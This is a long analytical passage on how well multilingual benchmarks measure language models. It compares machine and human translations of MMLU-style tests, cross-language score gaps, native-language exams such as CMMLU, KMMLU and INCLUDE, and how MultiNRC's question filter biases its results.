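| Language | EU20 (DeepL) | Okapi (ChatGPT) | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Romanian | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

DeepL scores highest in all five languages, and the version with the most human work comes last in three. This is probably because the scoring program gives higher scores to machine-like phrasing, although the human editors may have done a poor job. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in style and phrasing. A person may reorganise a sentence to make it sound right, which can lower its automatic score. The comparison is good evidence that DeepL's output is no worse than ChatGPT's in these languages, but poor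 evidence that it beats a professional translator.

The choice of translator affects results on individual questions. Thellmann and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers on EU20, translated with DeepL, and Okapi, translated with ChatGPT, using three tests that included MMLU. In 22.6% of cases, a model was right on one translation of a question and wrong on the other. These differences nearly cancelled out, leaving average accuracy at 49.9% with DeepL and 48.9% with ChatGPT. Not all of them were due to translation, because models that are partly guessing change their answers easily. Still, an average score is far more dependable than a claim that a model can or can't answer a particular question in Hungarian.

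### Machine and human versions side by side

The most direct test of machine translation is to give models the same questions in both machine and human translation. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, a study presented at the WMT machine translation conference. They used NLLB, an openly available translation model, to translate four tests into 198 languages, and compared the results with human translations where those existed.

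Scores on the human and machine translations mostly agreed, differing by about two points on average, in either direction, in the study's table. Each model also did well and badly in much the same languages on both versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. Some gaps were much larger. Aya-101, a multilingual model, scored 94% on a story-completion test in human-translated Burmese and 86% on the machine-translated version.

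This is encouraging, but none of the four tests is MMLU. They use short everyday sentences, and a question might ask which of two endings fits a story. They contain no American contract law and very little technical vocabulary, so they are about the easiest material to translate. The models were also fairly old.

The researchers tried to filter out bad translations by having another language model count serious errors. They report that this narrowed the gap between the two versions in most cases. But in their table, the gap narrowed in only 12 of 35 combinations of test and language and grew in several others, so automatic filtering can't yet replace a reader who knows the language.

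In *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how much careful translation adds. They built a set of tests in 17 languages, leaving out MMLU because of its faulty answer key and its many incompatible translations. Three native speakers each corrected a machine translation over several rounds, and GPT-4o-mini picked the best of the three versions. They had wanted a fourth person to choose, but that person tended to pick whichever version came first.

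They then gave two models the careful version and two quick machine versions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Task | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini | Careful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 33.7% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Completing code | 47.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Following instructions | 66.9% | 53.5% | 76.2% |
| Choosing software functions | 23.0% | 43.7% | 44.3% |

The large losses are in tasks where exact form matters. For example, if an instruction forbids the word "fuel", the translated word has to match the one the scoring program looks for. GPT-4o-mini also sometimes carried out an instruction instead of translating it.

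The science questions, which come from GPQA, are the closest to MMLU, and on these Llama scored only 2.1 points higher with the careful translation than with Google Translate. But its score with the careful translation was 35.8%, just 10.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. If Llama did no better than guessing on the badly translated questions, a loss of 2.1 points would mean that Google Translate had ruined nearly a fifth of them. The results for Qwen2.5 72B, which fell from 39.4% to 36.9%, imply a similar share. These estimates are rough, but they show why a small drop on a hard test should not be taken as proof of a good translation.

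### When translation flatters a model

Translation can also reveal the answer to a question. Thellmann and colleagues point to WinoGrande, a test in which a model works out which of two things a sentence refers to. For example, to complete "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too small," an English reader needs to know how suitcases work. In Spanish, "small" has to be *pequeño* for the trophy, which is masculine, or *pequeña* for the suitcase, which is feminine, so a model can choose correctly from the adjective's ending alone. An MMLU question that ends in a gendered article could reveal its answer in the same way if only one option agrees with it.

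Translationese is harder to spot. Singh and colleagues compared machine and human translations of MMLU's culturally sensitive questions in three languages. Models generally did better on the human version in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better on the machine version in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that much of the Yoruba in these models' training data was machine-translated, so the models handle Google's Yoruba better than a Yoruba speaker's. Another possible explanation is that the machine version stays closer to English wording, which would help a model that relies on its English.

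A developer who tests a model only on machine-translated Yoruba may report a higher score than the model would get on text written by Yoruba speakers.

The WMT study contains a similar case. On a test with two options per question, XLM-R, an older multilingual model, scored 49% with the human translation into Quechua, which is no better than chance, and 59% with the machine translation.

The choice of languages can inflate a model's score even when every translation is perfect. Test designers tend to choose low-resource languages for which they can find translators, and these usually have more text online than the languages they leave out. On a test of everyday cause and effect, the model BLOOMZ averaged 63.0% in the original test's low-resource languages, but 54.3% in the much larger group that Rajaee and colleagues added. Corrected for chance, which is 50%, the scores are 26% and 9%, so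 the original languages made the model look about three times as able as the added ones did.

Part of that fall may come from the translation itself, because NLLB's output is also worst in the languages with the least text. The pattern also isn't universal, since Aya-101 did slightly better in the larger group on two of its three tests. But a score averaged over "low-resource languages" still depends on which languages the designers picked.

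### The case for machine translation

Test makers use machine translation despite these faults mainly because people are slow and expensive. Plaza and colleagues describe a volunteer project to check the Spanish questions in Okapi. Although Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers to recruit from, the project's first two months saw more than 60 people check a third of the questions. Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025), in *LAG-MMLU*, had human editors correct MMLU questions in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast. Their test has 112 questions, so the margin of error on a score can be as much as nine points either way.

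The other advantage of translation is that every language gets the same questions. Lai and colleagues chose to translate for this reason, as did the EU20 team. A researcher can find and read the questions that a model answers correctly in Portuguese but misses in Lithuanian.

Whether machine translation is good enough depends on the size of the difference one wants to measure. If a model scores 88% in English and 58% in another language, guessing on ruined questions could explain the whole gap only if the translation had ruined 48% of the test, which a speaker of the language would notice within minutes. Translation errors could more easily explain a gap of four or five points, so somebody should read the Latvian questions before anyone concludes from such a gap that a model is worse in Latvian than in German.

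Plaza and colleagues suggest an easy way to choose which translated questions a person should check first. The tester takes the questions that a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in the other language, translates them back into English by machine, and asks the model again. If the model now fails in English too, the translation is probably at fault.

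## The same questions in many languages: how far scores fall

The most direct way to measure how much worse a model does outside English is to compare its scores on the same questions in English and in translation.

OpenAI published an early comparison across languages in March 2023. It translated MMLU into 26 languages with Azure Translator and tested GPT-4 on all of them. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 84.1% in Italian and 62.0% in Telugu, a major language of southern India. OpenAI emphasised that in 24 of the 26 languages GPT-4 did better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had done in English. That was impressive progress between models, but a Telugu speaker deciding whether to rely on GPT-4 would care more about the 23.5 points it lost between English and Telugu.

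### What a lower score can mean

A model can score lower in a second language because it reads that language less well. It can also understand a question in Hindi but answer it incorrectly because it learned the relevant fact from English text and fails to recall it when asked in Hindi.

Han and colleagues looked for signs of this in MuBench by counting how often a model picks the same option in two languages, whether or not the option is right:

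consistency = questions with the same answer in both languages / all questions

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right in English and 60 in Hindi. These may be the same 60 questions, or the two sets may share as few as 20. The more they overlap, the more likely it is that the model uses the same knowledge in both languages. Overlap also tends to rise with accuracy alone, so Han and colleagues divided the overlap by the model's average accuracy in the two languages.

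In one study, Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open model, was most consistent between related languages when it answered factual questions. Some pairs, such as Croatian and Serbian, matched almost perfectly. A model's Serbian score is therefore probably a better guide than its English score to how well it does in Croatian.

A model may also do worse because it splits the language's script into many small tokens, or because the translation damaged the questions. Finally, the scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it in an unexpected way. Such errors have produced some of the strangest results in this field.

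### MMLU-ProX: level in English, far apart in Wolof

For *MMLU-ProX* (2025), Xuan, Yang and colleagues translated MMLU-Pro into 28 languages, including French, Chinese, Nepali, Zulu and Wolof. Each of the 29 versions, including the English one, has the same 11,829 questions.

The team first corrected the English text, since any mistake there would carry over into every translation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then translated each question, criticised its own translation and revised it. A second AI model looked for serious discrepancies, which people then reviewed. Two professional translators rated 280 questions in each of 15 languages on a scale from 1 to 5. The law questions in Yoruba were rated so low that the team translated all of them again. In the final ratings for accuracy, Korean scored 4.90, French 4.68, Wolof 4.14 and Yoruba 4.06. The project cost about $80,000.

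Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models. These are the scores of five of the strongest:

| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 80.7% | 80.7% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 49.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 53.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6% | 76.9% | 71.6% | 63.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 80.2% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
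| o4-mini | 73.7% | 74.7% | 71.8% | 66.9% | 54.9% | 24.1% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are 0.3 points apart in English and 15.4 points apart in Wolof. Of the five models, Qwen3-235B scores highest in English and second-lowest in Wolof.

The paper's abstract mentions gaps of "up to 24.3%" between high- and low-resource languages. That figure matches the difference between the best French score (81.3%) and the best Yoruba score (57.0%), both from DeepSeek-R1. Most models' scores fall much further. GPT-4.1 drops 36.6 points between English and Wolof, and o4-mini drops 49.6.

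Bad translation can't explain all of this, because every model saw the same Wolof text. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 can answer sound questions in Wolof as well as it does in English, and has to guess at the questions that translation ruined, with about a 10% chance of being right. Its score of 58.6% would then mean that about 30% of the questions were ruined:

(79.5 − 58.6) / (79.5 − 10) ≈ 0.30

That is close to the worst case, since DeepSeek-R1 is probably weaker in Wolof than in English. Even if 30% of the questions were ruined, GPT-4.1 would lose only about 21 points, but it lost 36.6. The remaining 15 or so points must come from GPT-4.1 itself or from the way it gave its answers.

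Some scores in the table for all languages clearly don't measure ability. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 70.6% in Serbian, although Wang and colleagues had measured it at 72.6% on MMLU-Pro in English. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 0.0% in Czech, where random guessing would have scored about 10%. It must have failed to give answers in a form the scoring program could read.

Long reasoning sometimes helps most in the weakest languages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, scores 11.3 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 in Wolof and 9.3 higher in Yoruba, with no gain in English. Xuan and colleagues call reasoning a promising direction for this reason, but in their table, turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its English score from 71.8% to 74.9% and lowered its Yoruba score from 25.7% to 18.8%.

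### Do larger models close the gap?

MuBench covers 61 languages, more than twice as many as MMLU-ProX. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each question and translate it back into English to check that the meaning had survived. If a question failed their checks in one language, they dropped it from all of them, which left 12,592 MMLU questions per language. Human raters compared 900 of the translations with OpenAI's human-translated MMMLU and found them about equally good.

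They concluded that the gap between English and other languages "does not consistently narrow with increased model size". The MMLU results for Qwen2.5, a family of models trained in a similar way, illustrate this. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the second score divided by the first, after correcting both for chance.

| Parameters | English | Average over languages | Gap | Share of English ability kept |
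|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.1% | 26.3% | 4.9 points | 21% |
| 7 billion | 39.3% | 29.8% | 9.6 points | 33% |
| 14 billion | 41.3% | 31.6% | 9.7 points | 41% |
| 32 billion | 41.8% | 33.3% | 8.5 points | 49% |
| 72 billion | 43.8% | 36.3% | 7.6 points | 60% |

As models get larger, the gap in points between English and other languages doubles and then shrinks a little. The smallest model has a small gap only because it is close to guessing in every language. As a share of what each model can do in English, performance in other languages improves with every increase in size. The finding about size is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show that larger models are failing to catch up in other languages.

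The scores are low partly because Han and colleagues tested base models and compared the probabilities of full answers, the method that lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points in Hugging Face's comparison. The gap also varies a lot by task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the 72-billion-parameter model scored on average 28.8 points lower in other languages than in English.

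GPT-4o shows a similar contrast, losing 2.3 points on MMLU and 10.8 on HellaSwag. This might mean that translation affects exam questions, with their technical terms and fixed phrasing, less than it affects ordinary prose. I would not rely on GPT-4o's figures, though, because Han and colleagues gave it credit only for replies that exactly matched the expected answer. It averaged about 65% in German and 77% in Italian across all the tests, and I doubt its German is that much worse than its Italian.

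On MMLU-ProX, the larger Qwen3 models also narrowed the gap with English in some languages but not others. Between the versions with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the gap shrank from 12.1 to 9.4 points for Hindi and from 53.6 to 45.7 for Wolof, but grew from 50.2 to 53.9 for Zulu. However, the smallest version scored below chance in both Wolof and Zulu, so its gaps in those languages don't mean much.

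### English and Bengali

More than 230 million people speak Bengali, so it is a good test of whether models still do poorly in a language with many speakers. Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, used GPT-4o-mini to translate eight English benchmarks, including MMLU, into Bengali and tested ten open models on both versions.

They scored every reply in two ways. Exact matching gave credit only if the reply began with the expected answer. The alternative was to have another AI model judge whether the reply meant the same as the right answer, however it was phrased. These are the MMLU results for four of the models:

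| Model | English, exact | Bengali, exact | English, judged | Bengali, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.4% | 65.0% | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 58.7% | 81.7% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 22.6% | 55.2% | 88.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 28.2% | 64.8% | 36.0% |

By exact matching, the DeepSeek model (a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning) scored more than twice as high in Bengali as in English, because it tended to start reasoning before it gave an answer and did so more often in English. Three quarters of its English replies didn't begin with a valid option. It had the highest judged scores of all the models in both languages.

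Qwen had the reverse problem. It broke the required format in 14% of its Bengali replies but almost never in English, so exact matching made its gap 23 points instead of 14. Once the judge removed these effects, the three large models had similar gaps on MMLU, between 14.0 and 16.2 points.

Across all the tests and models, the average judged score was still lower in Bengali (0.63) than in English (0.79). The judge also made mistakes, particularly on HellaSwag, but leaving that test out makes the gap slightly larger.

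Translation errors may explain some of this drop, because nobody checked the Bengali questions one by one. The formula for ruined questions implies that translation would have to ruin about a quarter of the MMLU questions to explain all of Qwen's 14-point drop. That would be a very bad translation, though Thellmann and colleagues' audit of European languages found serious errors at rates close to that.

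Bhowmik and colleagues also examined how the models split Bengali into tokens. Bengali joins consonants into clusters, so the "ndra" in *chandra* (moon) is one written character. A computer stores it as five code points, the numbered units of the Unicode standard, and each takes three bytes. Llama 3's tokens cover 2.2 bytes of Bengali on average, less than one code point. An average Bengali word takes 7.9 tokens, compared with about 1.3 for an English word.

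A typical test prompt came to 811 tokens in Bengali and 146 in English. Users who pay by the token would therefore pay about five and a half times as much for the same content in Bengali, and less of it would fit in the model's context window. Mistral Small, whose vocabulary is about the same size as Llama 3's, needed only 408 tokens for the Bengali prompt, so the script doesn't make such a high count unavoidable.

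The evidence that the splitting also lowers scores is weak. The correlation between tokens per word and judged scores was −0.23, and the ten models share only four vocabularies. Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters split Bengali identically, but their average judged scores in Bengali were 0.35 and 0.75.

Here the gap did shrink with model size, from about 30 points for the smallest Llama and Qwen models to about 10 for the largest. This fits the corrected MuBench figures and Han and colleagues' remark that the gap starts to close once a model's English score nears the maximum. The gap on MMLU ranged from 14 points to almost 29, so Bhowmik and colleagues' description of it as nearly independent of the model seems wrong to me.

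### Claude's scores at the end of 2026

The newest models have much smaller gaps, at least in the languages for which developers publish results. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives four models' scores on Global-MMLU as percentages of each model's English score. Among the other languages, Spanish has the highest score for all four models, sometimes in a tie, and Yoruba has the lowest.

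| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

An older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed five earlier models that kept between 46.1% and 78.9% of their English scores in Yoruba. If the model with the lowest figure scored 75% in English, it scored about 35% in Yoruba, only about ten points better than guessing.

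The older table used MMMLU, and Global-MMLU appears to contain the same human translation into Yoruba. If Fable 5.2 scores 95% in English, it scores about 93.6% in Yoruba. It could not score that high if the translation had ruined more than about 2% of the questions. If the two translations are the same, the earlier models' large gaps must have come mostly from the models rather than the translation. This argument would fail if Fable 5.2 had memorised the Yoruba answers, which have been public since 2024.

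Reporting scores as percentages of the English score also makes the remaining gaps look smaller than they are. If Haiku 5.5 scores 90% in English, its Yoruba score is 78.3%, so it gives more than twice as many wrong answers in Yoruba.

Anthropic ran these tests with the models thinking at maximum effort. It found that this raised the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6's Global-MMLU score by about 7 points compared with no thinking. People who get quick answers in Yoruba may therefore see a larger gap than the table shows, but the page doesn't give results for quick answers.

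The table covers 15 of Global-MMLU's 42 languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the other 27, among them Igbo, Chichewa and Malagasy, only in its average of 94.0% over all 42. That average could hide a very low score in one language. I see no good reason to leave out the 27 separate scores, since Anthropic must have them to calculate the average.

Small differences between these averages also mean little. The same system card gives Fable 5 an average of 93.6%, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from June gives Mythos 5 93.2%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, yet the 0.4-point gap between them is the same size as Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5.

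Many languages are missing from the tests. Global-MMLU includes neither Wolof nor Zulu. Han and colleagues write that MuBench covers the 61 languages with the most native speakers, but it includes Icelandic, which has a few hundred thousand, and leaves out Yoruba, which has far more. Together, MMLU-ProX, MuBench and Global-MMLU cover fewer than a hundred of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

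### Is the English score a good proxy?

Testing in English is cheap, and most published scores come from English tests. If models that do well in English also do well in other languages, a developer could choose a model by its English score alone.

Models rank in fairly similar order in English and in other languages. For the fifteen models in the main table of MMLU-ProX, the rank correlation with English is 0.91 for both French and Hindi, 0.80 for Wolof, 0.72 for Yoruba and 0.67 for Zulu. Without GPT-4o, whose English score is suspect, the correlations for Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu are all about 0.8. The four Claude models rank in the same order in Yoruba as in Spanish.

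But these fifteen models range from 41% to 81% in English, and it is easy to rank a very strong model above a very weak one. English scores are much less useful for choosing between models of similar strength. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 beat Google's Gemma 3 27B in English, 71.5% to 66.5%, but scored only 24.1% in Telugu, where Gemma scored 55.9%.

The size of the loss is even harder to predict. Suppose a developer knows that GPT-4.1 keeps 54% of its English score in Wolof and assumes that other models do the same. The developer would then predict Wolof scores of 43.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39.9% for o4-mini. Their real scores were 58.6% and 24.1%, so the first prediction is almost 16 points too low and the second almost 16 points too high. The same method works well for Spanish, where both predictions are within three points of the real scores.

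An English score is a reasonable proxy for Spanish or French but a poor one for Wolof, where users most need to know how a model performs. Judging by the Claude figures, this may matter less for the best models than it did in 2025, even in Yoruba. But many people use smaller, cheaper models, and the spread in scores among current Claude models is still 11.5 percentage points in Yoruba, compared with 1.7 in Spanish.

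Xuan and colleagues also made a short version of MMLU-ProX, with 588 scored questions per language, that can be used to check a model directly instead of the full test. Its results differed from those of the full version by an average of 1.14 points. At that size, the margin of error is about four points either way, which is small enough to detect a difference as large as the one between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 in Wolof.

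## Exams written in the language itself

Researchers can use questions from exams that people already take in their own language instead of translating MMLU. Most countries have school exams, civil-service exams and licensing tests for drivers, doctors and gas engineers, and many past papers are online. Researchers collect these questions much as Hendrycks and colleagues collected MMLU's, and usually keep the multiple-choice format.

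### Chinese, Korean and Arabic counterparts of MMLU

For *CMMLU*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paid four people to gather about 11,500 Chinese questions in 67 subjects, from sources such as mock exams and quiz shows. More than 80% of the questions came from PDF files, so models are less likely to have read them in training. Some subjects, such as virology and world religions, also appear in MMLU. Subjects that either don't exist elsewhere or have different answers there, such as driving rules, Chinese food culture and traditional Chinese medicine, make up 22% of the test.

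This question from high school geography, slightly reworded, shows a format that is common in Chinese exams.

Which statements about the horizontal pressure gradient force are correct? (1) It directly causes wind. (2) It is the pressure that the atmosphere exerts at sea level. (3) It acts at right angles to the isobars. (4) It acts from high pressure towards low pressure.

- A. 1, 2, 3 and 4
- B. 2, 3 and 4
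- C. 1, 3 and 4
- D. 1, 2 and 3

The answer is C in any country. But the format makes the question harder, because the model has to judge four statements to earn one point. About 10.8% of CMMLU's questions work this way. GPT-4 scored 53.4% on them and 71.7% on the rest, so these questions lowered its overall score by about two points (0.108 × 18.3 ≈ 2.0).

The Korean test, *KMMLU*, is larger. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) downloaded 371,002 questions from 533 sources, including licensing exams, the civil-service aptitude test and the college entrance exam. Removing duplicates and faulty items left 243,777, of which 35,030 in 45 subjects form the test set. One civil engineering question is about the distance regulations require between an apartment building's outer wall and a road. Two of the researchers read a sample of 450 questions and judged that 20.4% required knowledge of Korea, with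 a margin of error of about four points. They also found the wording much more natural than that of a Korean translation of MMLU.

Son and colleagues also had human results for most of these exams, and they put the questions that people found hardest into the test set. They suggest that 80%, the pass mark for most of the licensing exams, is the minimum score for a human expert. But that pass mark applies to a whole exam, including the easy questions, and someone who just passes would probably score lower on the hardest questions.

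*ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 14,575 questions from eight countries, mostly from school exams. Subjects that often have specifically Arab content, such as Islamic studies, history and driving tests, account for 57.7% of the questions. This figure isn't comparable with the Korean 20.4%, because it includes every question in those subjects, whether or not its content is specifically Arab. Coverage of the Arab world is uneven, with Jordan supplying 42% of the questions and the United Arab Emirates about 1%.

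| | CMMLU | KMMLU | ArabicMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Chinese | Korean | Arabic |
| Questions | about 11,500 | 35,030 | 14,575 |
| Local content | 22%, by subject | 20%, by question | 58%, by subject |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% |

These scores date from 2023 and early 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4 had the highest score on all three tests, but its lead over the best model from a local developer was smaller in subjects with local content, and it was behind in Korean history.

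| Test | Local model | GPT-4's lead overall | GPT-4's lead in local subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Baichuan2-13B | 9.0 points | 2.6 points (China-specific subjects) |
| KMMLU | HyperCLOVA X | 6.6 points | −9 points (Korean history) |
| ArabicMMLU | Jais-chat 30B | 10.2 points | 7.7 points (humanities) |

Baichuan2 beat GPT-4 in eight Chinese subjects when neither model was given solved examples. Six were specific to China, and the other two were arts and philosophy, which contain a good deal of Chinese material.

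Training mainly on the local language was not enough for a high score, though. Polyglot-Ko, a model with 12.8 billion parameters trained only on Korean, scored 29.3% on KMMLU, barely above chance. Qwen-72B, a much larger model trained mostly on English and Chinese, scored 50.8%. Most of KMMLU tests general knowledge, which a model can learn in other languages.

*Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (2023) introduced a similar test called IndoMMLU. GPT-3.5 passed only the primary school exams, and none of the 24 models tested did well on Indonesia's local languages and cultures.

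### Do native and translated tests rank models differently?

OpenAI had reported 80% for GPT-4 on an Arabic translation of MMLU, 7.5 points above its score on ArabicMMLU. Koto and colleagues suggest that the larger share of Arab content made their test harder. GPT-4's scores by subject don't support this well, since it scored lower in STEM (70.2%), where local content is rarest, than in the humanities (73.2%). The questions may have been harder in general.

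To see whether native tests and translated MMLU would lead a developer to choose different models, Thellmann and colleagues ranked their 29 models on seven native tests and compared each ranking with the one from MMLU machine-translated into the same language. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Native test | Content | Tau | Models in both top fives |
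|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and health licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Quizzes on culture, geography and news | 0.85 | 4 |
| DanishCitizenTest (Danish) | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 3 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams, only 224 questions | 0.72 | 3 |
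| SwedishFacts (Swedish) | People and events in Sweden | 0.51 | 3 |

Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the two tests rank about 22 of those pairs in opposite orders, and a tau of 0.51 means that they do so for about 99.

The low agreement on SwedishFacts may be partly due to its format, since it is the only one of the seven tests in which models write their own answers. Local content alone doesn't explain it, because almost every question in the Danish citizenship exams is about Denmark and the rankings there still agree well.

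High agreement was also easy to achieve, because the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to 70 billion or more. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether translated MMLU improved predictions of native scores when they already knew each model's size and its score on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test in the same language. They fitted two regressions:

native score ~ log(size) + reading score

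native score ~ log(size) + reading score + translated MMLU score

Adding translated MMLU to model size and reading score explained 12.8 percentage points more of the variation in Skolprov scores, but only 0.9 points more for the Danish exams. For SwedishFacts, the improvement was no larger than chance could produce. For the Estonian school exams, model size and reading score already explained 95.4% of the variation, and translated MMLU added 2.4 points, about half of what was left.

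Translated MMLU is therefore a decent substitute for native school and professional exams when the aim is to rank models that differ widely in size, but it is a much weaker guide to what those models know about Sweden. All five languages are Nordic or Baltic, so the result may not hold for Korean or Yoruba.

### INCLUDE: exams in 44 languages

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) worked with native speakers to build *INCLUDE*, a collection of 197,243 questions in 44 languages, taken from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. About 60% of the questions were new, and the rest came from earlier tests, including ArabicMMLU. The exams include school and university exams, professional certificates, and local licences such as those for driving cars or boats.

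Romanou and colleagues sorted the exams by how much the answers depend on the place:

- **Region-agnostic (34.4% of questions):** mathematics, physics and other subjects with the same answers everywhere.
- **Region-explicit (18.8%):** laws, regulations and professional rules.
- **Cultural (16.4%):** subjects tied to a region's history, language or customs.
- **Region-implicit (30.4%):** subjects that may vary from place to place, such as business practice.

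They labelled whole exams, so a question about percentages in a law exam counts as regional.

Most researchers lack the resources to run the full set, so there is a smaller version with 22,635 questions. It has at most 550 per language, 500 on regional subjects and 50 on STEM. GPT-4o scored 77.3% on it with five solved examples, compared with 70.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 54.5% for Gemma-7B.

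GPT-4o's scores varied widely between exams in the same language. It averaged 71.3% in Greek but scored 54.1% on Greek medical licensing questions. In Persian it scored 43.2% on professional certification exams and more than 66% in geography and sociology. It might have done worse on the licensing and certification exams because they cover local rules or because professional exams are hard. Region-agnostic questions were also among the hardest, since many of them involve mathematics or chemistry.

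History allows a fairer comparison because many countries set exams on both their own history and world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. The two exams share a language and a broad subject, so the most likely reason is that GPT-4o had less knowledge of the country's own past. National history exams might also be more detailed, which would make them harder even for a model with equal knowledge of both.

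The limit on reply length also affected scores more in some languages than in others. When Romanou and colleagues raised it from 50 tokens to 512, GPT-4o's average score rose by 3.1 points, but its score rose by 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian. In the languages with the largest gains, its replies often began with an explanation, and the short limit cut them off before the answer, which an evaluator who can't read Uzbek could easily mistake for a lack of knowledge.

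### Is the model worse, or the exam harder?

Native tests differ enough that a lower score in Korean than in German may only mean that the Korean exam was harder. KMMLU's test set contains the questions that Korean candidates found hardest. IndoMMLU leaves out mathematics, a subject that models of the time found difficult, because English tests already cover it. Some ArabicMMLU questions have only two options, so random guessing scores 29% on the test, compared with 25% when every question has four. INCLUDE's smaller version always uses four options, but Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of subjects differs between languages, and that exams from different sources may differ in difficulty even within one language.

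Human results could put the exams on a common scale only if the candidates were comparable. A model might beat 70% of candidates in both Germany and Korea without performing similarly in both. Some KMMLU exams are open only to people with nine years' experience in their industry, and beating 70% of them is much harder than beating 70% of school-leavers.

A translated test gives every language the same questions, so scores can be compared across languages. Supporters of native tests can reply that these questions test foreign knowledge in every language but the original. KMMLU has a question about the Korean nurses' code of ethics, while a Korean translation of MMLU has questions about American medicine and law. If a model scores five points lower in Korean than in German on translated MMLU, the gap may be real, but it is measured partly on questions that neither Koreans nor Germans have much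 reason to ask.

This reply is convincing for law, history and politics, but much weaker for mathematics and physics, which schools teach in similar form almost everywhere. In those subjects, researchers can use translated questions to compare languages with little loss of relevance.

### MultiNRC and the effect of keeping only hard questions

Another drawback of existing exams is that models may have seen them in training. For *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025), native speakers wrote 1,055 new questions: 338 in French, 392 in Spanish and 325 in Chinese. The questions cover grammar, wordplay, traditions, and mathematics that depends on local knowledge.

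In one Spanish question, someone is going to Cancún in 2026 and wants to be there for Candlemas (*Día de la Candelaria*) and two full weekends. Choosing the right flights requires knowing that the holiday falls on 2 February. The answer is to arrive on Friday 30 January and leave on Monday 9 February.

OpenAI's o3-pro had the highest score, 49.0%, followed by o3 at its high reasoning setting with 45.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 45.1%. Scale AI, which built the test, presented these scores as evidence of a substantial gap in models' cultural reasoning. However, Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong. The five were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

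On any question that passed this filter, at most two of the five models were right, so their average could not exceed 40% in that first run. In the published results, versions of the same five models average about 26%. The filter built low scores into the test, so they don't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions in French, Spanish or Chinese.

The filter also puts the five models at a disadvantage. Suppose each of them answers 80% of all the questions correctly and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at most two are right is

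0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 0.058

About 6% of the questions pass the filter. The five models average 38% on those questions, while a sixth model of the same ability, not used in the filtering, still scores 80%. The real effect is smaller because models tend to find the same questions difficult. But Gemini was used in the filtering and o3-pro and o3 were not, so Gemini's third place may understate its ability.

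Comparisons between languages are also unreliable, because the filter removed questions that were too easy in each language separately. Models had their lowest average mathematics scores in Spanish, but if they had been better at Spanish, question writers would have needed harder Spanish questions to pass the filter.

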